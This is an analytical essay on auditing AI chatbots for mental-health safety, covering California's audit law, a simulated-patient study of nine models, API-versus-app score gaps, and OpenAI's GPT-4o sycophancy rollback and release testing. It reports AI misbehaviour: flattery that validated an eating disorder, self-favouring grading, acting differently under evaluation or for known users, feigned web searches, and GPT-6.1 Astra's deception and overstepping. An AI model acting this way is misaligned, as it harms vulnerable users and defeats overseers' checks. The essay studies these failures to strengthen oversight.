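An independent auditor who sees only selected documents can still be wrong. One remedy is to embed auditors in the company for months, where they can question engineers, watch a launch decision and ask for logs on the spot. Mökander and colleagues want access to facilities and staff for a similar reason. An embedded auditor at Meta might have heard about any pressure to be less cautious, which would not appear in a rulebook.

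Such an auditor may lose independence, because someone who depends on the product team for information every day has a reason to stay on good terms with it and may start to help with its work. AB 1405 addresses some of this risk. It bars registered auditors from examining systems they materially designed or operated, so an auditor who helped rebuild a crisis filter could not later audit it. It also prohibits them from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit, and an audit firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

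An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version does not. A lead auditor could sign a favourable report and accept a job offer from the company days later, as long as the two sides had not discussed it before. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and the law states that reasonable payment is not in itself a conflict of interest. Long placements would make these weaknesses worse but would also give auditors most of what Adam's Law fails to guarantee. A sensible compromise would be to let auditors work on site and question anyone, forbid them to advise on fixes, and restore the waiting period.

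A company that commissions its first audit in 2028 could also use an unregistered firm. California has until 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due, to open its register of auditors, and auditors don't have to register before then. The detailed rules on independence apply to registered auditors, so the only safeguard of the firm's independence would be the requirement in Adam's Law that the auditor be an independent third party.

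### Costs and the supply of auditors

No one in the debate estimated what an audit would cost a company, and the legislature's fiscal analyses cover only the state's own costs, in rough terms. TechNet and the Chamber called the expense to companies substantial, and the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called it disproportionate for small firms. The exemption until 2032 largely addresses the concern about small firms.

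The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) predicted "major" yearly costs for the Attorney General's public report but gave no figure. The California Assembly's *AB 2023 (Wicks and Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a twin bill, estimated that writing rules for audits would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The enacted law requires neither the report nor the rules, and the predicted costs may have been a reason to drop the report.

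Registering auditors may cost more than either. The responsible agency estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier draft of the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If the estimate still holds and fees cover the cost, 50 registered auditors would each pay at least $100,000 a year, which would discourage small specialist firms and university groups.

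Accountancy firms are better placed to do these audits. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants argued that this kind of work is already part of its members' profession, and AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own professional standards instead of several of its requirements. They know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, which is most of what Adam's Law requires. Judging whether a chatbot handled a suicidal 14-year-old well takes different skills, and firms will have to hire or bring in people who have them.

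Demand is also uncertain. The Senate committee had no objective estimate of the number of operators in California and cited one count of more than 100 companion apps worldwide. Probably few of those earn $500 million a year, and a single audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, so the first round may involve only a handful of large companies. Auditors will also have customers under an Illinois law, SB 315. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, as MLex (2026) reports. SB 315 requires an audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The two states' laws will need auditors from overlapping groups at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, arguing that more capable systems need new standards, and they also supported AB 1405. Some AI companies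 therefore accept outside audits in principle, although trade associations oppose them for companion chatbots.

### A warning from New York City

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received very few. The Comptroller's staff re-examined companies the department had already checked and found far more possible violations than the department had.

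Complaints are a poor way to enforce an audit law, because the people it protects rarely know that an audit is missing. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software sorted the applications, and a parent in California is unlikely to ask whether a chatbot's last audit is more than two years old. Injured children and their parents can sue over failures of the crisis protocol and several other safeguards, but only public prosecutors can sue over a missing audit. Under Adam's Law, the Attorney General receives a summary of every audit, which makes a late one easier to notice, but the law creates no list of the operators that must be audited. If a company decides its product is not a companion chatbot, it files nothing, and the Attorney General would have to discover the omission independently.

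## Static audit: nine chatbots tested with simulated patients

Adam's Law requires a company to summarise the tests it has run on its chatbot but does not describe a good test. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, provides a detailed example. A team of psychiatrists and AI researchers tested nine chatbot models in 810 conversations with simulated patients. Using simulations allowed the team to let conversations go wrong in ways that would have been unethical with real patients.

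The team was looking for gradual harm that single-message tests miss, in which replies that would be kind in most settings worsen a particular person's illness. For instance, agreeing with someone's interpretation of events is usually harmless, but it can strengthen a person's belief that the neighbours are sending signals.

### How the simulation works

Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five conditions with six aims. The conditions were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment (a fear of abandonment that leads people to test relationships and seek constant reassurance). Each simulated user wanted the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, offer reassurance, become their main emotional support, agree that their symptoms were trivial, or treat their suffering as admirable.

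Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user, following a paragraph of instructions based on the profile. One depressed user describes serious distress as ordinary stress and keeps inviting the chatbot to agree that nothing is wrong. A user with psychosis describes coincidences in a way that invites the chatbot to treat them as deliberate, but never asks it to agree. The instructions prohibited direct requests for methods of self-harm, violence or crime, so bad replies could not be attributed to such requests.

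The simulated user also had to steer the chatbot towards a failure. The team used Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, in which one model writes messages, reads the replies and adapts its approach. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. The team ran each profile three times against each of the nine models, producing 810 conversations and 6,329 turns, with a median of eight turns per conversation.

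Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged every conversation, scoring it from 1 to 10 on 39 scales. Thirteen of these were relevant to mental health, such as encouraging dependence or playing along with delusions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately. The main measure was "concerning behavior", scored from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Stopping a conversation at the first failure could have distorted the scores, so Weilnhammer and colleagues continued the shortened conversations to ten turns. The average score rose by only 0.23 points, according to their preprint.

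### Checking the patients and the judge

Models acted as both patient and judge, so the reliability of the results depends on how well the models match human judgement. The team recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States, who gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges from the conversations. The doctors gave the simulated patients an average realism score of 4.15 out of 5 and rated only 1% of the messages as clearly artificial.

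Agreement about safety was much weaker. A correlation of 1 means two raters rank the exchanges in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.49 between a doctor and the model judge, and 0.41 between two doctors who read the same exchange. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as one independent clinician. This is fair, but it is a low standard, because the doctors often disagreed about whether a single reply was harmful. Only ten of the doctors named a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

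Agreement with the judge was higher for whole conversations, reaching 0.73 on a similar measure when Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored 270 of them. But Weilnhammer had also helped write the profiles and choose the scales, so this was not an independent check. When Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both judged the full set, their scores correlated at 0.91. The choice between them therefore mattered little, although they could make the same errors.

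When four of the tested models acted as judges, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that each graded its own replies more leniently, scoring them about 0.9 points lower than the others did. Claude Opus 4.5, which graded whole conversations, was not among the nine models tested, so those scores avoid this problem. The turn scores do not avoid it entirely, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own replies. It had also played the patient in those conversations.

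The team therefore audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 again, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both patient and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that the runner-up, GPT-5, had scored with the original patient and judge. The comparison is not exact because the patient and judge differed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably deserved its first place.

Commercial interests could also have influenced the work. One of the lead researchers worked at Microsoft AI, Microsoft ran the doctors' ratings as part of its product development, and no Microsoft chatbot was among the nine. The team released its transcripts, scores and code, so others can check for bias.

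### What the audit found

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour and xAI's Grok 4 the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Serious failures were common among the eight models other than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 482 of their 720 conversations (two-thirds), at least one reply scored 7 or more before the conversation ended. The same happened in two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations.

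| | Highest scores | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's condition | Psychosis, mania | Depression, insecure attachment | OCD |
| What the user wanted | Admiration for an extreme state, dependence, help with a risky action | Confirmation of a belief, agreement that symptoms are trivial | Reassurance |

The safety of replies also depended on how a user's condition and aim combined. Simulated users with OCD usually received fairly safe replies, except when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. Depressed users who presented their suffering as profound received replies that did more to enable self-harm. When the team simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, the replies were markedly safer, so the aims alone did not cause the failures.

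GPT-5 and both Gemini models did well with some profiles and badly with others, which a single average per model would hide. In some conversations the chatbot fostered dependence or avoidance, and in others it endorsed harm to other people. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one kind of harm can worsen another, since a more empathetic chatbot may enable overt harm less often but encourage more dependence.

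Scores rose as conversations continued, fastest for mania and psychosis, though some conversations recovered. To test whether early correction helps, the team took the first reply that scored 7 or more in each of 482 conversations and continued the conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from a calmer version. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower after the calmer version, and the benefit lasted for all five turns measured. A filter that rewrites the first bad reply would therefore help, but only slightly on a ten-point scale.

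The two-thirds figure does not measure the share of real patients who receive harmful replies. The researchers call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot cover every kind of patient. The term is reasonable for the range of problems, since others probably exist, but doubtful for their frequency, because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail and most real users are not. The scores also measure only replies, and nobody can observe whether a simulated patient got worse.

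The audit is also not suited to finding rare faults, since a failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of not appearing in three runs of a profile. It is better at showing which patients and aims a model handles badly on average.

### An estimate of the cost

Weilnhammer and colleagues published no total cost, but their data support a rough estimate. The doctors completed 31 rating sessions at $65 each, or $2,015. The main run needed just under 20,000 model calls, including one for each user message, reply and turn score, and 810 for the conversation scores. At an assumed 2 to 10 cents each, those calls would have cost about $400 to $2,000. Repeating the scoring with other judges and reworded instructions would have added to the total.

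Expert time was probably the largest expense. Three psychiatrists developed the profiles, and scoring 270 conversations takes 45 hours at ten minutes each.

Repeating the audit is much cheaper. A new model needs 90 conversations, or about $45 to $220 on the same assumption, so a developer could run them before every release. Cheap repetition is valuable because the nine models were already ageing when the results appeared. Publishing the profiles lets developers train against them, though memorising answers would not be enough because the simulated users vary their messages.

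### What stands between the model and the user

The team accessed all nine models through APIs, using the intermediary service OpenRouter, and acknowledged this as a limitation. A chatbot's app or website adds several components that can change the answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes directly in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. The last column of the table shows how these Stanford researchers handled each component.

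| Component | In the consumer product | In a typical API test | In the Stanford comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The company may send different accounts or requests to different model versions | The tester names a model | Same network, and one subscription tier per company; hidden routing remained possible |
| System prompt | The company adds its own hidden instructions | None, unless the tester writes one | The team tried versions that circulate publicly |
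| Memory | The chatbot may draw on earlier conversations and saved preferences | The model receives only what the tester sends | Off |
| Retrieval and other tools | The chatbot may search the web before answering | Off, unless the tester requests them | Off where possible; the team asked Gemini not to search |
| Model settings | The company chooses how much randomness and reasoning to allow | The tester can adjust some of them | The team varied them on two benchmarks |
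| Filters | Separate software may block or alter a reply | Often different or absent | Invisible from outside |

Between March and May 2026, the team put identical questions to seven products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the API and the web interface. The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy. The researchers asked every question five times by each route, in a new chat each time. Their software submitted the two versions within seconds of each other, so an update between them was unlikely to explain a difference in the answers.

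All seven products scored lower through the web interface than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 4.6 points, about the same as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Answers were also less consistent on the web, where two attempts at the same question agreed 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The largest average gap was in sycophancy, which is also the most relevant to the mental-health audit. In this benchmark, a model reads a post by someone asking whether they behaved badly, and then a second version with the moral roles reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is sycophantic. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model did not side with the writer both times.

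| Product | API | Web interface | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6 | 44.2 | −28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 66.8 | −19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 68.1 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 66.2 | −10.8 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 75.6 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6 | 78.8 | −7.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 70.6 | +3.0 |

GPT 5.3 Instant ranks last of the seven through the API and third on the web. Its own results differ so little that the change could be chance, and it ranks higher on the web mainly because the others do worse there. Someone using the API results to choose the least flattering chatbot would have ranked it far too low.

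### Trying to imitate the product through the API

The gap would be only a nuisance if testers could copy the product's settings into the API. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways, first by adding publicly circulating versions of the companies' system prompts for the five products that had one. The API answers became less consistent, like those on the web, but the average difference in scores fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are higher than 3.4 because they ignore direction, so gains and losses do not cancel out.) The circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

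The researchers then varied the randomness and reasoning settings on four models. Changing the randomness had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning mattered in only one case. However, they tested this on only two benchmarks, one for social bias and one for common sense. No one has ruled out that changing these settings could reproduce the much larger gap in sycophancy.

The cause of the gap is therefore unknown. Memory and web search are unlikely to explain much of it, because the team switched them off where it could. The companies may have served a different version of the model on the web, routed some requests elsewhere or applied filters that outsiders cannot see. Most users leave memory and search on, so the gap they experience could be larger or smaller than the one the study measured.

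This could skew the mental-health audit in either direction. Its sycophancy scores tended to rise and fall with its scores for concerning behaviour, so if the consumer products flatter more than the APIs, the audit may overstate their safety. But consumer products may also have crisis filters and helpline messages that the APIs lack, which would make them safer than the audit suggests. Wang and colleagues used single questions from standard benchmarks and sent no messages from people in distress, so their results cannot show whether the consumer products are more or less safe than the audit suggests.

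The large differences between models would probably remain after a change of route. Wang and colleagues found that both routes gave nearly the same ranking when benchmark scores were far apart, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.11 when scores were close together. If that pattern holds here, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 would probably stay at opposite ends of the mental-health ranking, but the order of the models between them is less certain.

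The audit averaged about 700 messages per model. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 web queries every three hours, and at that rate an auditor could repeat the whole set directly on one consumer product in about 14 hours. The main obstacle is legal, since companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their websites.

Companies can also help auditors, as they did with a larger mental-health evaluation that the research organisation Transluce published on 31 August 2026. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants and found that newer models had become much better at responding to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role play about suicide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how their APIs differ from their apps. OpenAI and Anthropic also shared anonymised information on how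 real users seek support, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. Such cooperation solves much of the access problem, but the auditor then depends on the companies it is assessing.

### A dispute over voting information

Companies sometimes challenge a bad result by pointing to differences between the API and the product. In November 2026 the US broadcaster NPR reported on a test of chatbots' answers to questions about voting. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its API. The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web.

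Anthropic's objection was plausible. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information among the company's election safeguards, and an API test would miss any part of that safeguard that belongs to the consumer app. But the web results answer the objection well, because they come from the product that voters use. Publishing both sets of results question by question would be better still, since averages can be similar even when individual questions change in opposite directions.

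The same argument arose earlier over Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, for which journalists tested chatbots' election answers only through APIs. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless", saying the public would not use the developer version of its Llama 2 model to ask about elections. Proof News pointed out that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may use the same models without knowing it. Both had a point, since an API test is evidence about products built on the API, but the tester should not present it as a test of the company's own app.

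Even a test on the web depends on asking what voters ask, and outside testers have to guess how common each kind of question is. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and users more often asked where candidates stood on an issue.

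### Ten turns against months of use

The simulated patients had no history with the chatbots and talked to each for at most ten turns, whereas Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months. Scores were still rising when many of the audit's conversations ended, but some conversations recovered within ten turns, so predicting scores at turn 300 would be guesswork. Simulated patients also follow the same instructions throughout, while real patients may start to sleep less, withdraw from friends or trust the chatbot more.

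*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, offers some evidence that people do change. The 992 participants were asked to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. One group used an ordinary model, another used a model that remembered earlier conversations, and a third used a model that had information from a questionnaire. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalised models also affected people's attitudes and behaviour when seeking advice and sharing information.

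An audit made of separate conversations cannot detect such changes, no matter how many it includes. To simulate a longer relationship, the auditor would have to carry memories from one conversation to the next and decide how the patient changes in between. Psychiatrists could write plausible rules for those changes, but checking the rules would require observing real people over weeks. Even the five-day experiment was short, and its participants were volunteers seeking everyday advice, so it provides little evidence about people in crisis.

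### When the model can guess who is asking

A chatbot may also notice signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were unaware, because the judge could only find recognition that appeared in the text. The doctors' realism ratings do not settle the question either, because each doctor saw only single exchanges. A simulated patient who presses towards the same failure for ten turns may look less natural over a whole conversation.

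Transluce has studied a related effect, in which a model responds to the user's apparent identity. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues explain in *user awareness in frontier models* that some coding tools place the user's e-mail address in the text the model reads. Models can also identify some authors from their writing style alone. The study appeared in August 2026 and covered 280 identities, four tasks and 24 models, according to *Models Notice Who Is Asking* in the newsletter highlearningrate (2026).

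Some models changed their behaviour when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or to belong to certain AI organisations. Zhong and colleagues report that models including Claude Sonnet 5 could express less confidence about their own behaviour, show less suspicion of potentially harmful requests and reason more often. The effects varied by model and by individual. According to highlearningrate's summary of the results, famous figures in AI caused only small shifts, but these were statistically significant and often occurred even when the model did not mention recognising anyone.

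Effects of this size could not explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 in the mental-health audit, where the simulated users played patients, not researchers. They matter more when an auditor works under a recognisable name and the models being compared perform similarly. The bias can also make an audit exaggerate the danger to the public, because a chatbot that is less suspicious of a famous safety researcher may comply with requests it would refuse from a stranger. Auditors can measure the effect by sending the same messages from a named account and an anonymous one.

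## A harmful update that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has access to its models that outside auditors lack. Before releasing a new model, it can run its own tests, ask experienced staff to talk to the model, and try it on real users. In April 2025, it used both staff and users to check an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, but still released a version so sycophantic that it withdrew the update within days.

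OpenAI published a short account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The second account describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

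### What changed in training

Before this update, OpenAI had made several large updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a lot of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

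The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

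This explanation is plausible but tentative. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time to see which caused the problem. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

### What each check reported

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result | Why sycophancy got through |
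|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | None of them tracked it |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure mentioned | Someone who wants approval is not a malicious user |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers found it slightly "off" | Nobody explicitly flagged it; some testers worried more about tone and style |
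| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Flattery can improve all of these measures |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, and compares how the two groups respond. The method falls between a static audit and production monitoring, because the version is fixed but the conversations are real. OpenAI's test had realistic inputs, which most static audits lack, but its weakness was that it measured users' approval. Users probably did approve of the update, so a larger test would only have estimated their approval more precisely.

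Some testers felt uneasy about the update, but its metrics were good. OpenAI released it, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a policy reviewer who read only the rules would have found no fault. Checking for a control behind each rule, as in the review of Meta's rulebook, would have revealed that no release test enforced this one. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process.

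### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but neither account includes the number who used this version.

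Meanwhile, users had complained, some with alarming examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI's safety evaluations already covered questions about health, so this failure was close to something the company tested. But a set of health questions can easily omit a user who presents an illness as an achievement and asks for praise. The later audit with simulated patients deliberately included such users.

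### Why the checks failed together

Suppose a company runs three checks, each of which misses 30% of faults, and stops a release if any check finds a fault. The misses are independent if a fault that gets past one check is no more likely than any other fault to get past the next. In that case, the probability that a fault gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The misses were not independent at OpenAI, where none of the formal checks measured sycophancy.

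If no check measures a category of fault, the checks jointly miss everything in it. Let *q* be the share of all faults that belong to such a category, and keep each check's overall miss rate at 30%. Each check then misses (0.3 − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the other faults. If those misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three checks is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × [(0.3 − *q*)/(1 − *q*)]^3.

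| Faults that no check measures | Each check alone misses | Three checks together miss | Four such checks together miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the checks share a gap that covers a tenth of faults, their joint miss rate is about four times as high as it would be without the gap, and adding a fourth check with the same gap hardly lowers it. The second column, which shows how well each check performs alone, is the same in every row, so a company that knows only those figures cannot tell which row applies to it. To find out, it has to compare the faults that each check missed.

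The A/B test counted the fault in favour of the release. Training had rewarded the model for earning approval, and the test then treated approval as a sign of quality, so an update that flattered people more could score better in both. A reward signal and a release test that rely on the same kind of rating do not provide independent evidence.

The 2.7% figure also holds only if a single alarm is enough to stop a release. OpenAI instead weighed a vague warning from its testers against good numbers from elsewhere. If a company stops a release only when at least two of three independent checks flag it, it misses 21.6% of faults, eight times as many. But letting any single check stop a release delays more sound updates. If each check wrongly flags 10% of sound updates, that rule holds up about 27% of them, compared with about 3% under the two-out-of-three rule. These delays matter to a company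 that updates its chatbot every few weeks, which helps explain why it might overrule a tester who can't say exactly what is wrong.

### Criticism from outside

The first account did not satisfy outside readers. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user on the company's forum complained that the company talked about a more "intuitive" personality without addressing the absurd praise people were receiving. Willison welcomed the detail in the second account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

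Mowshowitz also said that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions before the update, and that the update made this much worse. If so, the rollback removed the increase but left the original problem in place. A/B tests compare two versions, so they cannot reveal a fault that both have to the same degree.

Nearly everything known about the failed checks comes from OpenAI. Its accounts omit the test scores, the number of users in the A/B test and the testers' notes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which set out to compare the company's statements with its actions, also relied on publicly reported information. OpenAI's admission that it released the update despite its testers' doubts is easy to believe, since it embarrasses the company. Its explanation of what went wrong in training is harder to assess, because an outsider would need the reward signals and intermediate models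 to test it.

### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block releases. The promise partly replaced weighing results against each other with letting one bad result stop a launch.

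OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

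A sycophancy test covers the fault that this update exposed, but another fault that no test measures could still be released in the same way. OpenAI's later work on replaying real conversations is more ambitious because it does not require anyone to write prompts for each kind of fault in advance.

### Release tests built from real conversations

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, starts with recent conversations between users and the current model. The company removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and language-model graders count the known kinds. OpenAI uses the resulting rates to forecast how often the known kinds will occur after release, and can check the forecast by applying the same graders to real traffic.

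Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four successive GPT-5 "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared its method with OpenAI's existing release test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble in the past.

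| Question | Replayed conversations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Did they predict whether a misbehaviour would rise or fall, where its rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more? | 12 of 13 cases | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Did they do so in all comparable cases, including small changes? | 20 of 27 | Difficult prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Were their forecasts for GPT-5.4 closer to the real rate than a guess of no change? | In 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average | The previous model's rate |
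| How often did a model asked to classify the conversations call them tests? | 5.1% | Real conversations: 5.4%; conventional tests: 99% to 100% |

The first row is the most favourable to the method, but a release manager could not have used it directly because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. The third row covers GPT-5.4. The team had registered the prediction that its forecasts would beat a guess of no change, and overall they did not, partly because many rates barely changed between the two models. The team also revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results it used to check them.

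The last row is more encouraging, since it suggests that replays largely avoid the problem of evaluation awareness.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, but some were much further off. OpenAI expected GPT-5.4 to use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product. So even a company testing its own model can face the kind of gap that outsiders face between an API and a consumer app.

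A large replay would probably have shown the April 2025 update's flattery many times, since users noticed it within days. But someone would still have had to look for it, and none of the 20 categories is specifically for sycophancy. The closest are emotional reliance, in which the model encourages harmful dependence, and a mental health category for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

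| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The forecasts were for a slight improvement on the old rates in both categories, but both got worse, and emotional reliance more than doubled. These are only two categories in one release, but they are the two most relevant to a repeat of the GPT-4o failure, so the method does not yet look like a dependable safeguard against one.

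The automated audit might have done better, since it looks for problems that don't have a category yet. In a retrospective test, it found the calculator trick in GPT-5.1, the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Replays are worse at detecting harm that develops slowly. The new model writes only one reply, and any earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, so the new model's flattery cannot build up over several replies. The team tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful gain in accuracy. That is reassuring for ordinary chats but probably less so for conversations that last for weeks. OpenAI also does not expect replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

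Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the test using public data. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. OpenAI cautions that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects. That gap would most affect audits for emotional dependence.

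### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, test results led OpenAI to the opposite decision. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected it to be much better at working without human help, which makes overstepping more dangerous. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay, while most other accounts describe it as a cancellation.

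The decision is some evidence that OpenAI kept its May 2025 promise, since deception was among the faults it had said would block a launch. It is weaker evidence that the company would now stop an update like the GPT-4o one, because the tests detected the fault in 2026, while in 2025 the only warning came from people who felt that something was slightly wrong.

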